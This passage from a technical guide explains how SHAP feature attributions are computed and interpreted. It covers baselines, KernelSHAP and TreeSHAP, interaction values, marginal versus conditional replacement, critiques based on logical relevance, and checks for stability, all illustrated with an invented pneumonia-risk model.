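The theorem takes v as given. It determines how to divide the output among the features, but not what the output would be with some features absent. Most models can't process a record with half its columns missing, so the user has to choose a rule for replacing absent features. The replacement values might come from one reference patient, from many patients in turn, or only from patients who resemble this one on the features still present.

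These rules can give very different attributions for the same model and patient, so "the SHAP value of asthma" is only defined once the rule is stated. Two investigators who agree on the replacement rule must get the same exact values, which LIME does not guarantee. Sundararajan and Najmi are therefore too harsh when they call the uniqueness result "meaningless" because attributions vary between rules. The guarantees also apply to v and not directly to the model, so under some rules a feature that the model never uses can still receive a non-zero value.

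SHAP values also depend on which scale the investigator chooses for the model's output. Many classifiers compute log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), before converting them to a probability p. On the log-odds scale, the SHAP values in the running example are about +0.99 for age, +0.96 for low oxygen and −0.42 for asthma, so age and low oxygen no longer tie. Because no general formula converts one set of values into the other, an investigator should report the scale along with the baseline.

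### KernelSHAP

Calculating SHAP values exactly requires evaluating v for every coalition. Three features have 8 coalitions, 20 features have about a million, and the 46 columns of the pneumonia data have about 70 trillion. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes exact calculation as generally infeasible above 20 features.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, estimates the values from a sample of coalitions. Like LIME, it fits a weighted linear surrogate to the model's outputs. But it has no penalty for complexity, and the weight of a coalition depends only on k, the number of features that are on:

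weight = (d − 1) / [ C(d, k) · k · (d − k) ]

C(d, k) is the number of coalitions of size k. Lundberg and Lee proved that when a linear surrogate is fitted to all the coalitions with these weights, its coefficients are the Shapley values. LIME and SHAP therefore differ more in their settings than in their method, and LIME's usual settings don't produce Shapley values.

For the empty and full coalitions the formula divides by zero. KernelSHAP treats these weights as infinite, so the surrogate has to match the model exactly on the baseline and on the explained input, which guarantees completeness. In the running example the other six coalitions all get a weight of 1/3, and the best surrogate is 0.15 + 0.20·O + 0.20·L − 0.10·A. These are the coefficients that LIME gave with equal weights, but the constant is 0.15 instead of 0.20, so this surrogate gets the patient's risk right. (The coefficients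 agree only because no interaction in the model involves more than two features. Equal weights would give each feature in a three-way interaction a quarter of it, and the Shapley value gives each a third.)

The surrogate is still wrong for some other patients. It gives a patient with asthma alone a risk of 0.05, while the model gives 0.15. Completeness ensures that the SHAP values sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, even when the model isn't additive.

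SHAP's weights also favour different perturbations from LIME's. With 15 features, a coalition that keeps only one of them gets the same weight as a coalition that keeps 14, and 1,716 times the weight of one that keeps seven. LIME's kernel gives most weight to copies that keep nearly everything. A SHAP value is therefore not local in LIME's sense, because it averages a feature's effect over coalitions of every size between the baseline and the patient. Removing this patient's asthma and changing nothing else would raise the predicted risk by 0.20, a change that asthma's SHAP value of −0.10 does not measure.

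In practice, KernelSHAP samples coalitions with probabilities proportional to their weights and always includes the empty and full ones (*shapr*, 2025). Adding the complement of each sampled coalition makes the estimates much less variable. In experiments on several datasets, *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) found that with this pairing, bias and variance were both close to zero after 256 samples. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) notes another advantage of the method, which is that every sampled coalition helps to estimate every feature's SHAP value.

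The amount of computation also depends on the baseline. With 100 reference patients, each coalition takes 100 runs of the model, so explaining one prediction with 256 coalitions takes 25,600 runs. That is quick for a small model but slow for a large neural network.

### TreeSHAP

Many models for tabular data are ensembles of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the patient is over 65, and ends in a leaf that holds a number. The ensemble adds up the numbers from all its trees. Computing Shapley values exactly is intractable for some kinds of model, but TreeSHAP, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee introduced in 2018, does it quickly for trees.

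To find v for one coalition, the algorithm walks down a tree. Where the tree splits on a feature in the coalition, the algorithm follows the branch that matches the patient's value. Where the tree splits on an absent feature, the algorithm takes both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. Repeating this for every coalition would take too long, so TreeSHAP sends all the coalitions down the tree together. At each leaf, it records the proportion of coalitions that arrive there separately for each coalition size, because the Shapley formula weights coalitions by size. Because of additivity, it can then explain each tree separately and add up the results.

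For T trees with at most L leaves and a depth of D, TreeSHAP's running time grows with T·L·D² instead of T·L·2^d, where d is the number of features. Lundberg and colleagues used it to explain a prediction by 1,000 trees of depth 10, over 100 features, in 0.08 seconds. TreeSHAP handles missing features by weighting each branch by its share of the training data, and the values it computes under this rule are exact, with no sampling noise. A later version fills in missing features from a set of reference inputs instead, and its running time grows with the size of that set. The two versions can disagree when features are correlated, so "we used TreeSHAP" doesn't tell readers which rule was used.

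TreeSHAP's speed matters most for whole datasets. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) estimated that sampling methods would need almost two days of processor time to produce values as steady as TreeSHAP's for its kidney-disease data, which had 333 features. Newer algorithms are faster than TreeSHAP on deep trees. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports that, on five text datasets, TreeSHAP took between 27 and 1,707 milliseconds per input, and a successor called Linear TreeSHAP took between 7 and 87.

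TreeSHAP also replaced measures that lacked consistency, meaning they could give a feature less credit after the model was changed to rely on it more. One earlier method assigned credit using only the order in which a tree splits on features. Lundberg, Erion and Lee tested it on a tree that returns 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. For a patient with both symptoms, cough received 40 points of credit. They then added 10 points to the output for any patient with a cough, and the new tree split on cough first. Cough's credit fell to 25 under the earlier method, while its SHAP value rose from 30 to 35.

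Because SHAP values for trees take little compute, people also train a tree ensemble to imitate another model and run TreeSHAP on the imitation, as *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) describes. The attributions are exact for the imitation, but how well they describe the original depends on how closely the two models agree, including on the altered inputs that SHAP uses. Exact methods also exist for several other kinds of model. The simplest is for a linear model with independent features, where a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average.

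### Interaction values

SHAP interaction values report part of what single SHAP values conceal. For features i and j, the calculation asks how much the effect of i changes when j is present:

Φᵢⱼ = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 2)! / (2 · (d − 1)!) ] · [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) + v(S) ]

Here S runs over the coalitions without i and j. The 2 in the denominator divides the interaction equally between Φᵢⱼ and Φⱼᵢ. For asthma and low oxygen, the second bracket is −0.20 whether or not the patient is over 65, and each of the two coalitions has a weight of 1/4, so the entry is −0.10. Subtracting a feature's interactions from its SHAP value leaves its "main effect", which goes on the diagonal:

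| | O | L | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | +0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| L | 0 | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| A | 0 | −0.10 | 0 |

The table matches the formula, since asthma has no main effect and its whole SHAP value comes from its interaction with low oxygen. The alternative model, in which asthma lowers everyone's risk, would have −0.10 on the diagonal and no interaction, so this table can distinguish two generalisations that the ordinary SHAP values could not.

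It does so cleanly because the interactions involve only pairs. Suppose a model returns 1 if three features are all present and 0 otherwise. Against a baseline with none of them, each feature has a SHAP value of 1/3, each of the six off-diagonal entries is 1/4, and each main effect is −1/6, even though no feature changes the output by itself. When higher-order interactions are possible, it isn't safe to read a main effect as what the feature does alone.

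Lundberg and colleagues used interaction values to study an ensemble they had trained to predict deaths among 14,407 Americans over about twenty years. A systolic blood pressure of 180 added between 0.2 and 0.6 to the log of the predicted hazard, depending mostly on age, with a larger increase for younger people. The model always assigned men a higher risk than women, but the gap was widest at about age 60. For the kidney data, sampling methods would have needed more than three years of processor time to calculate the interaction values. Even with TreeSHAP, calculating them multiplies the running time by the number of features.

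### From single explanations to a global ranking

To rank features for a whole model, users commonly compute SHAP values for many inputs and average the absolute values for each feature. This keeps positive and negative contributions from cancelling out, but it also discards their direction, so a feature that always raises the model's output can have the same score as one that always lowers it.

If the eight kinds of patient in the invented model are equally common and the baseline stays the same, the mean absolute SHAP values are 0.125 for low oxygen, 0.10 for age and 0.025 for asthma. Asthma comes last because its SHAP value is zero for six of the eight kinds. If only one patient in ten had asthma and one in ten had low oxygen, independently of each other, asthma's mean would fall to 0.001. The model would be just as dangerous for the one patient in a hundred with both. An investigator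 who looked only at the top of the ranking would miss the pattern that made the pneumonia project reject its neural networks.

Lundberg and colleagues found the same thing in the mortality model, where blood protein had a low global score but high blood protein greatly raised the predicted risk of a few people. They recommend plotting a dot for every person to show how large an effect is, whether it raises or lowers the prediction, and how many people it applies to. It also helps to plot a feature's SHAP values against the feature's own values. If people with the same blood pressure have widely different SHAP values for it, some other feature is interacting with it.

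A model can depend on a feature even when the feature's score is zero. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a function of two features, with data that lie only on a ring. The function varies with both features around the ring, but the SHAP value of one of them is zero at every point on it. This is possible because SHAP also runs the function on combinations away from the ring, where its outputs were chosen to cancel the effect. The paper recommends shuffling each column of the data separately before computing and averaging the values. It proves that a feature with a small average on the shuffled data has little influence on the output, and the proof also covers KernelSHAP's estimates. Real models are unlikely to cancel an effect this exactly by accident, but shuffling adds very little computation.

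### Agreement with human judgement

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit as SHAP does, using two simple situations and participants recruited online. In one, 30 people divided the sickness score of a patient with both fever and cough. The score is 2 with both symptoms, 5 with only one and 0 with neither. In the other, 52 people divided a $5 profit among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly. Only the highest number of correct answers determined the profit. SHAP gives the symptoms 1 point each and the men $3, $2 and nothing. The most common human answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or with DeepLIFT, a method that passes contributions backwards through a neural network.

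Later studies found similar results. In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 people to divide a 60-point rise in risk between a fever and a cough, where the risk rose only if both were present. The most popular answer was an equal split. A year later, 33 people explained twelve cases from four tiny models, and their consensus matched the Shapley-based methods in every case.

These results are decent evidence that Shapley's rule fits common ideas about sharing credit. They provide little evidence about faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. The participants knew exactly how the output was computed and only had to divide up a number. Nobody knows how a real network computes its output, which is why the investigator wants an explanation. Lundberg and Lee explicitly assume that a good explanation should match one from a person who understands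 the model.

A SHAP value doesn't necessarily show how a model's output would change if a feature were removed. "A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" gives the example of a sickness score that is 2 for a patient with both fever and cough. Each symptom gets a SHAP value of +1, which seems fair. If the cough went away, the score would rise to 5, although a reader might conclude from the +1 that it would drop.

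Intuition can also lead people to trust an explanation for the wrong reason. Kumar and colleagues cite fieldwork in a company where managers judged a model useful because its highly weighted features matched their expectations. They also cite a study where many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready to deploy. For the invented model, the −0.10 for asthma is surprising but at least has the right sign, whereas an explanation that matched a doctor's expectations about asthma would be wrong.

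## How to choose the baseline and treat correlated features

The SHAP value of −0.10 for asthma comes from comparing the patient with someone who has none of the three features. An investigator could instead choose a baseline patient who has only asthma. This person's risk is also 0.15, so SHAP still divides a difference of 0.30 among the features. Age again gets +0.20, but low oxygen gets only +0.10, because that is all it adds for someone with asthma. Asthma gets 0, because both patients have it.

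| Baseline | Baseline risk | Over 65 | Low oxygen | Asthma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three features | 0.15 | +0.20 | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| Asthma only | 0.15 | +0.20 | +0.10 | 0 |
| Low oxygen only | 0.45 | +0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| All eight kinds of patient, equally common | 0.35 | +0.10 | +0.075 | −0.075 |

The model and the patient are the same in every row. The value for asthma in the second row is zero because the patient and the baseline patient don't differ in asthma, not because the model ignores it. The values in the third row sum to zero because both patients have a risk of 0.45, with age raising it by as much as asthma lowers it. Each value in the last row is the average of the values against the eight baselines.

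### Choosing the comparison

A baseline of all zeros is easy to set up, but zero often has no particular meaning. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and sex. With this baseline, a man's sex gets an attribution of 0 if men are coded as 0, but −10 if men are coded as 1 in an otherwise equivalent model. Using the average of each feature avoids this problem, but the baseline person is then partly male and partly female, and a nonlinear model may treat such an input strangely.

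Sometimes it is useful to give the baseline the same value for a feature as the case being explained, so that the feature gets no credit. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest comparing a rejected loan applicant with someone who has the same age and other unchangeable features, so that all the credit goes to things the applicant could change. An investigator who wants to know about asthma instead needs a baseline patient without it. If that patient is otherwise identical to the one being explained, the SHAP value for asthma is the difference between the model's outputs for the two patients, 0.45 − 0.65 = −0.20.

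Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, show how much the comparison matters with an invented hiring system for a moving company. It has two features, whether the applicant is male and whether the applicant lifts well. Half of the applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. No woman in the data lifts well. One model gives every man a score of 1 and every woman 0, while the other gives 1 only to men who lift well. Both models give 1 to a man who lifts well, and four methods explain his score as follows:

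| Method | Source of replacement values | Any man: male | Any man: lifting | Men who lift: male | Men who lift: lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP as first defined | Applicants who match on the features present | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| KernelSHAP | All applicants | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| QII | Each column separately | 0.10 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| IME | All combinations, equally likely | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

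All four methods use Shapley's formula, and none of the differences come from sampling error. In the first row, lifting gets half of the credit in a model that never uses it. For the model that hires men who lift well, the first three methods give being male less than 0.08. Most applicants are men, so replacing this man's sex with that of a random applicant rarely changes it. If an auditor instead compares him with a woman who lifts well, sex gets the entire difference of 1, because the model rejects her. An auditor who used only the first three methods might conclude that sex hardly affects this model's decisions.

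Merrick and Taly therefore propose that investigators state the comparison as a question before computing anything. To explain why a grading program gave an essay a B+, for instance, they would compare it with essays that got an A− rather than with all essays. Merrick and Taly tried this on a model of loan defaults that had rejected a borrower with a high income. The borrower's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00 with the usual baseline of all applications, but 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 with a baseline of accepted applications only. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution in both cases. The second baseline is closer to what the borrower would ask, which is why they were rejected when others were accepted.

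An average over many baselines can also hide large effects that cancel out. When a model predicted 210 bicycle rentals for one hour, the hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3. Yet against more than 60% of the individual baselines, the hour had the largest attribution of any feature, sometimes positive and sometimes negative. Merrick and Taly recommend looking at the spread as well as the average, and they use the spread to calculate confidence intervals. With 100 randomly chosen baselines, the estimate for the hour was −10, with a 95% interval from −36 to 15. Using the full test set narrowed the interval to 0.0 to 5.1.

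### Two ways to replace absent features

When the baseline is a set of people, there are two common rules for filling in the features outside a coalition. Marginal replacement takes their values from everyone in the set. Conditional replacement takes them only from people who match the explained input on the features inside the coalition. If x_S are the actual values of the features in coalition S, and X_R are the replacement values of the rest, the two rules are:

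Marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

Conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

E is an average over the set. The rules agree if the features are independent, but they can differ a great deal when features are collinear and one can stand in for another. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an extreme case. The model's output equals x₁, and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ that the model does not use. Each feature is 0 in half of the cases and 1 in the other half, and both are 1 in the case to be explained.

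| Features present | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under marginal replacement, adding x₁ always raises the output by 0.5 and adding x₂ never changes it, so the SHAP values are 0.5 and 0. Under conditional replacement, x₂ being 1 implies that x₁ is 1 too, so whichever feature is added first gets the whole 0.5. Averaging over both orders gives each feature 0.25. In the hiring example, lifting likewise got half of the credit because every applicant who lifts well is a man.

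Marginal replacement has a different weakness, which is that it runs the model on inputs that never occur. To find the value for x₂ alone, for example, it combines x₂ = 1 with x₁ = 0. This does no harm if the model ignores x₂, but it can distort the results for other models. The model x₁ + 10·x₁·(1 − x₂) also gives 0 when both features are 0 and 1 when both are 1, but it gives 11 for the impossible input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0. As a result, its marginal SHAP values are +3 for x₁ and −2.5 for x₂. Conditional replacement never runs the model on that input, so it gives 0.25 each, as before.

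Models can behave oddly on inputs whose features contradict each other, because training did not constrain their behavior there. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a dataset with an added column that is the product of two others. Replacing the value in only one of these three columns almost always makes the product wrong, so marginal SHAP values partly depend on how the model handles contradictory inputs.

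Conditional values also depend on which columns the investigator includes. Suppose the eight kinds of patient in the running example are equally common, and the hospital also records inhaler prescriptions, which every patient with asthma has and nobody else does. The risk model doesn't read that column. Without it, asthma gets −0.075 and low oxygen +0.075. With it, conditional replacement gives asthma and the inhaler −0.033 each and low oxygen +0.067. Asthma loses more than half its credit, and the two columns together get less credit than asthma did alone. Kumar and colleagues prove the general result and point out that two fairness audits of the same function could disagree for this reason. They also discuss a proposal to add causes before their effects. This would give all the credit to asthma if asthma is the reason for the prescription, but the attributions would then depend on how much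 the investigator knows about causes.

Conditional values are also difficult to estimate. Chen and colleagues point out in their 2022 survey that hardly anyone in a dataset will be exactly 5.879 feet tall, so there may be nobody to average over except the person being explained. When every value in the explained input is unique, whichever feature is added first gets the whole difference, so averaging over all orders gives every feature equal credit. Sundararajan and Najmi found that a tiny amount of noise in the data made the attributions of all ten features identical in a linear model of diabetes. Investigators can accept near matches, assume that the data follow a normal distribution, or train a second model to estimate the missing averages. But they usually can't check the result, because nobody knows the true conditional averages.

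KernelSHAP uses marginal replacement. The original TreeSHAP approximates conditional replacement, but Kumar and colleagues note that it can't give credit to a column the trees never use, because the trees contain no information about it.

### Which rule is right

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional replacement and treated the marginal version as an approximation that is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is the correct definition, because a program's inputs cause its output regardless of the causal relationships in the outside world. To learn what one input does, an investigator should set it to a value and let the others vary as they normally do, as in an experiment. The investigator doesn't need to know how asthma and inhalers are related in real patients, because the intervention changes only the program's inputs. For this reason,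 many papers call marginal values "interventional" and conditional values "observational".

Sundararajan and Najmi also object to conditional values. In their diabetes model, seven of the ten features had a coefficient of zero, but conditional replacement still gave those features non-zero attributions. Marginal values draw objections too, and Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two a "catch-22". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes an argument from work on risk management that marginal values can be implausibly large for correlated features because they rely on inputs that never occur in real data.

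*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right rule depends on what the investigator wants to know. The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults and ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional SHAP values. They then set up to ten features to their averages, in ranked order. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk of default much faster. This result was guaranteed, because for a logistic regression on the log-odds scale, a marginal SHAP value is exactly the change that comes from setting that feature to its average. The experiment doesn't prove that marginal values are better in general, but it does show that they are useful for predicting how changing a feature will change the model's output. Janzing and colleagues' tests on linear models have the same limitation, since the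 "true" contributions they used are marginal SHAP values.

For the opposite case, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others (retraining can change which one it keeps). Ranking the genes by conditional values found more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values. A biologist choosing genes for further experiments would want this, because a gene that the lasso dropped may still be the one that matters. But marginal values also found more of the 40 when they switched to an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated features. The switch took seconds, while preparing the conditional values had taken six hours. When the question is about the data, it may be better to change the model than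 the attribution method.

Marginal values suit a belief claim better because the claim is about the model. If a model uses the inhaler column but not the asthma column, "the model uses asthma" is false, even though conditional replacement gives asthma credit. The difference would matter if the hospital admitted an asthmatic patient without an inhaler prescription. The investigator should also check the model's outputs on the altered inputs, in case a few impossible ones, like the 11 above, account for most of an attribution.

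Conditional values suit claims about which information the predictions track, whether or not that information is an input. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model of five-year mortality on survey data from 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index wasn't an input, but it had substantial conditional values because it correlates with features that were inputs. The same calculation could reveal that a lending model's predictions track race even without race as an input, though Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary correlation analysis could also find such proxies. Neither kind of value shows that a feature causes anything in the world. Even a perfect conditional value for asthma would only describe how predictions vary among patients like those in the data.

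### Irrelevant features that rank above relevant ones

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) raises an objection that applies even when the features are independent and the calculation is exact. It starts from a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing them at their actual values guarantees that prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

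One of their examples is a decision tree with four features, each 0 or 1. The output is 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, and 0 otherwise. In the input to be explained, every feature is 0, so the output is 0. Keeping features 2, 3 and 4 at 0 guarantees this output, and no other minimal set of features does, so feature 1 is irrelevant. But with all sixteen possible inputs as the baseline, feature 1 has a SHAP value of +0.17 and the three relevant features have −0.12 each, so the irrelevant feature ranks first.

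Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four such features. In 62% of them, at least one input had an irrelevant feature with a larger absolute SHAP value than a relevant one. This happened in about 10% of the roughly one million combinations of function and input, and an irrelevant feature ranked first in fewer than 0.2%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings occur for functions of this kind with any number of features.

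LIME can credit a feature that makes no difference to a patient's predicted risk, and Amoukou and Brunel prove that SHAP can do the same, even when the features are independent and the calculation is exact. For the patient over 65 with asthma and normal oxygen, age and oxygen alone determine the predicted risk of 0.35. But with all eight kinds of patient as the baseline, SHAP still assigns asthma −0.025, because some of those patients have low oxygen.

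A SHAP value describes how a feature shifts the average output, while logical relevance concerns what guarantees a particular output. In the decision tree, the output can be 1 only if feature 1 is 0. Learning that it is 0 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8, which is why its SHAP value is positive. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers and rejects the defense that SHAP values and relevance answer different questions. It argues that some features are crucial to a prediction and still get a SHAP value of exactly 0, and that any reading of such a value would mislead decision-makers.

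The reply is right that the two notions differ, but the objection is still a good reason not to read a SHAP ranking as a list of what a prediction depended on. The misranking in the decision tree also depends on the baseline. Suppose the investigator asks why the output is 0 rather than 1, and compares the input only with the three inputs that give 1. Feature 1 is 0 in all of them, so its SHAP value is 0, and the other features get −1/3 each.

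Later work from this line of research keeps Shapley's formula and changes v. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes new versions of v and a simple modification to the SHAP software. *The Explanation Game* (2025), which shares its main title with Merrick and Taly's paper, traces the flaws entirely to the usual choice of v. It instead bases v on whether a coalition's features are sufficient for the prediction. If v is 1 for sufficient coalitions and 0 for the rest, the decision tree's features 2, 3 and 4 get 1/3 each and feature 1 gets 0. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) formally requires a feature's score to be zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The new scores can also explain classes with no numerical order, such as types of disease.

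The repaired scores help establish whether a prediction depended on a feature at all. They are less useful for a claim such as "asthma lowers risk", because they don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. For the patient with a risk of 0.45, no two of the three features guarantee that exact number, so age, low oxygen and asthma each score 1/3. Yet age and low oxygen raise this patient's risk, and asthma lowers it. Sufficiency also covers every possible combination of values, including those that never occur, so one strange output on an impossible input can make a feature count as relevant.

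## How to check that the numbers are repeatable and true of the model

After choosing a baseline and a replacement rule, an investigator still needs to check whether the attributions are repeatable and whether they describe the model. They can rerun the method with new random seeds, vary its settings, compare SHAP with LIME, retrain the model, and remove or insert the top features while watching the output. It makes sense to start with the seeds, because the investigator can't interpret a difference between two settings, methods or models without knowing how much the attributions vary when only the seed changes.

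### Rerun with new random seeds

KernelSHAP samples coalitions of features and LIME samples perturbations, so a second run on the same input gives slightly different numbers. The investigator repeats the run perhaps ten times and records the spread of each attribution. The check fails if a feature changes sign between runs, if two features swap ranks, or if the spread is about as large as the attribution itself. The usual cause of failure is too few samples. TreeSHAP has no sampling noise, so it always passes.

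In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Parv Patel measured this noise for both methods. Patel trained a random forest on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then explained its predictions for 120 people. Each KernelSHAP explanation used 1,500 coalitions and 40 reference people, and each LIME explanation used 5,000 perturbations. Between runs, age's share of the total attribution varied about five times as much with LIME as with KernelSHAP. The median rank correlation between two runs, which is 1 if both rank the features in the same order, was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME.

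Choosing reference cases at random also adds noise. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, ran KernelSHAP 20 times on one neural network that classified breast tumours, with 50 new reference cases each time. They counted a pair of features as unstable if the order of the two reversed more than 10% of the time. Of the 435 pairs, 11% were unstable, falling to 4% with 200 reference cases. *Position* (2026) argues that stability depends on the combination of model and explanation method, so each new model needs its own reruns.

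### Vary the settings

The next step is to vary the settings for which nobody has a strong reason to prefer one value, such as LIME's kernel width or the number of bins. A claim fails this check if it depends on one of those settings. In the German credit data, for example, halving the kernel width reversed a fifth of the LIME signs. Changing the baseline is different because it changes the question. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* counts dependence on the baseline as a failure only if researchers leave their baseline unstated or present the result as if it didn't depend on one.

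Data preparation is also a setting, though people rarely record it with an explanation. Patel tested numerical discretisation, which replaces exact numbers with a few bins. Patel kept the trained forest fixed but replaced each person's age with the midpoint of its bin. The test used six versions of the ages, with 3, 5 or 10 bins that were either equally wide or held equal numbers of people. With three equally wide bins, for example, everyone under about 41 became 29. Patel then compared each change in the age attribution with a noise floor, the amount the attribution moved between two runs on the original ages.

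KernelSHAP's attribution for age changed by between 2.4 and 59 times its noise floor in the six versions. LIME's changed by more than its noise floor in only two, both with three bins. In the other four, the change was no larger than the difference between two ordinary runs. Rounding may still have caused those smaller changes, since Patel used the same seeds before and after rounding, but a user comparing two separate runs could not have noticed the effect.

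The rounding hardly changed the predictions: at most 5.8% of people moved to the other predicted class, and the forest's AUC, originally 0.914, never fell below 0.910. But depending on the version, the KernelSHAP value for age moved well beyond the noise for between 45% and 94% of people while their predicted class stayed the same. The order of the features changed much less. The median rank correlation was at least 0.979, and the top three features were usually the same. A claim that age was among the three most influential features would normally have held after the rounding, but a claim about how much age contributed might not have.

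A steady R² for LIME's local surrogate is no evidence that LIME's attributions are steady. The surrogate's median R² was 0.545 on the original ages and stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 in all six versions. With three equally wide bins it was 0.544, although LIME's attribution for age had moved by about three times its noise floor. When Patel turned on LIME's own binning, the median rose to about 0.62, but the surrogate was then fitting binned features.

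The experiment doesn't show that LIME is the more robust method. Rounding changes the input that the forest receives, and Patel proves that KernelSHAP's new values are exactly those of the original forest for the rounded person and rounded reference people. If the forest treats a 22-year-old as 29, a faithful attribution may have to change. Completeness also requires the SHAP values to account for any change in the output, while LIME can put it in the surrogate's constant term. LIME's noise may also hide a similar effect. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it covers only one feature of one dataset and one type of model.

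### Compare SHAP with LIME

In an early study, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) examined how often explanation methods conflict in practice. They interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all said that the raw values of different methods weren't comparable, so the data scientists compared the top features, their order and their signs instead. Krishna and colleagues turned these comparisons into measures. For example, feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only the shared features that also hold the same position.

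For the patient with a risk of 0.45, SHAP gives age +0.20, low oxygen +0.20 and asthma −0.10. LIME with the narrower kernel gives +0.20, +0.14 and −0.16 for the same features. SHAP's top two features are age and low oxygen, while LIME's are age and asthma, so feature agreement for k = 2 is only a half, even though all the signs match. Sampling can't explain the difference, because both calculations used all eight possible inputs.

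Krishna and colleagues also compared six methods on four real datasets. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The researchers then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do. The samples were small, and the interviewees all worked for American technology and finance companies, but the finding is plausible because they had no established procedure to follow.

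More recent work looks at why the methods disagree. *GRANITE* (2026) focuses on differences in how they divide up interactions and treat correlated features. *XALIGN* (2026), which compares TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME, adds that methods can disagree in regions where the data are sparse or the model's behaviour is locally unstable. The three methods sometimes gave opposite signs for the same range of a feature's values. *XALIGN* treats such conflicts as a guide to where an analyst should look more closely, which is more useful than choosing one method over the others.

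Before treating a difference between SHAP and LIME as a conflict, the investigator should check that both methods explain the same output on the same scale, with the same features and comparable baselines. In the invented model, the two would still differ after these checks because asthma and low oxygen interact. If each feature's effect did not depend on the others, SHAP and LIME would give identical values on the eight inputs, whatever LIME's kernel width. The conflict therefore suggests that asthma's effect depends on something else.

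Agreement between SHAP and LIME can be misleading for the same reason. With equal weights, LIME gives the same values as SHAP, and both leave out that asthma matters only when oxygen is low. *XALIGN* treats agreement as evidence that an explanation isn't an artefact of one technique, but not as proof that the relationship is correct. That evidence is limited because both methods summarise the model's outputs on altered inputs and can miss the same thing.

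### Retrain the model

To see whether a finding depends on one training run, the investigator retrains the model on the same data with a new seed and recomputes the attributions. The finding would fail this test if, for example, the most important feature dropped to third place. The test only works if changing the seed changes the model. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 ensembles of trees without randomly sampling rows or columns, and all 50 produced identical rankings. In such cases, the investigator should resample the training data instead.

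Retraining a model can change its explanations far more than sampling noise does. For the tumour data, 87% of feature pairs were unstable across 20 retrained neural networks, compared with 11% when only the reference cases changed. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) also holds SHAP fixed and varies the model. It compares models that agree in their predictions and attributes the remaining differences in their explanations to model type.

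Caraker and colleagues prove that some of this instability is unavoidable. Their theorem is about rankings of features by overall importance, such as the mean absolute SHAP value, and it uses three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- It is stable if it is the same for every retrained model.
- It is complete if it decides the order of every pair, without ties. (This has nothing to do with completeness in the sense of attributions that sum to a difference in output.)

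No ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear and different training runs put them in opposite orders. Suppose income matters more than the debt-to-income ratio in the model from one run, and the ratio matters more in the model from another. A complete ranking must put one of these features above the other, and a stable ranking must use the same order for both models, so the ranking will be unfaithful to one of them.

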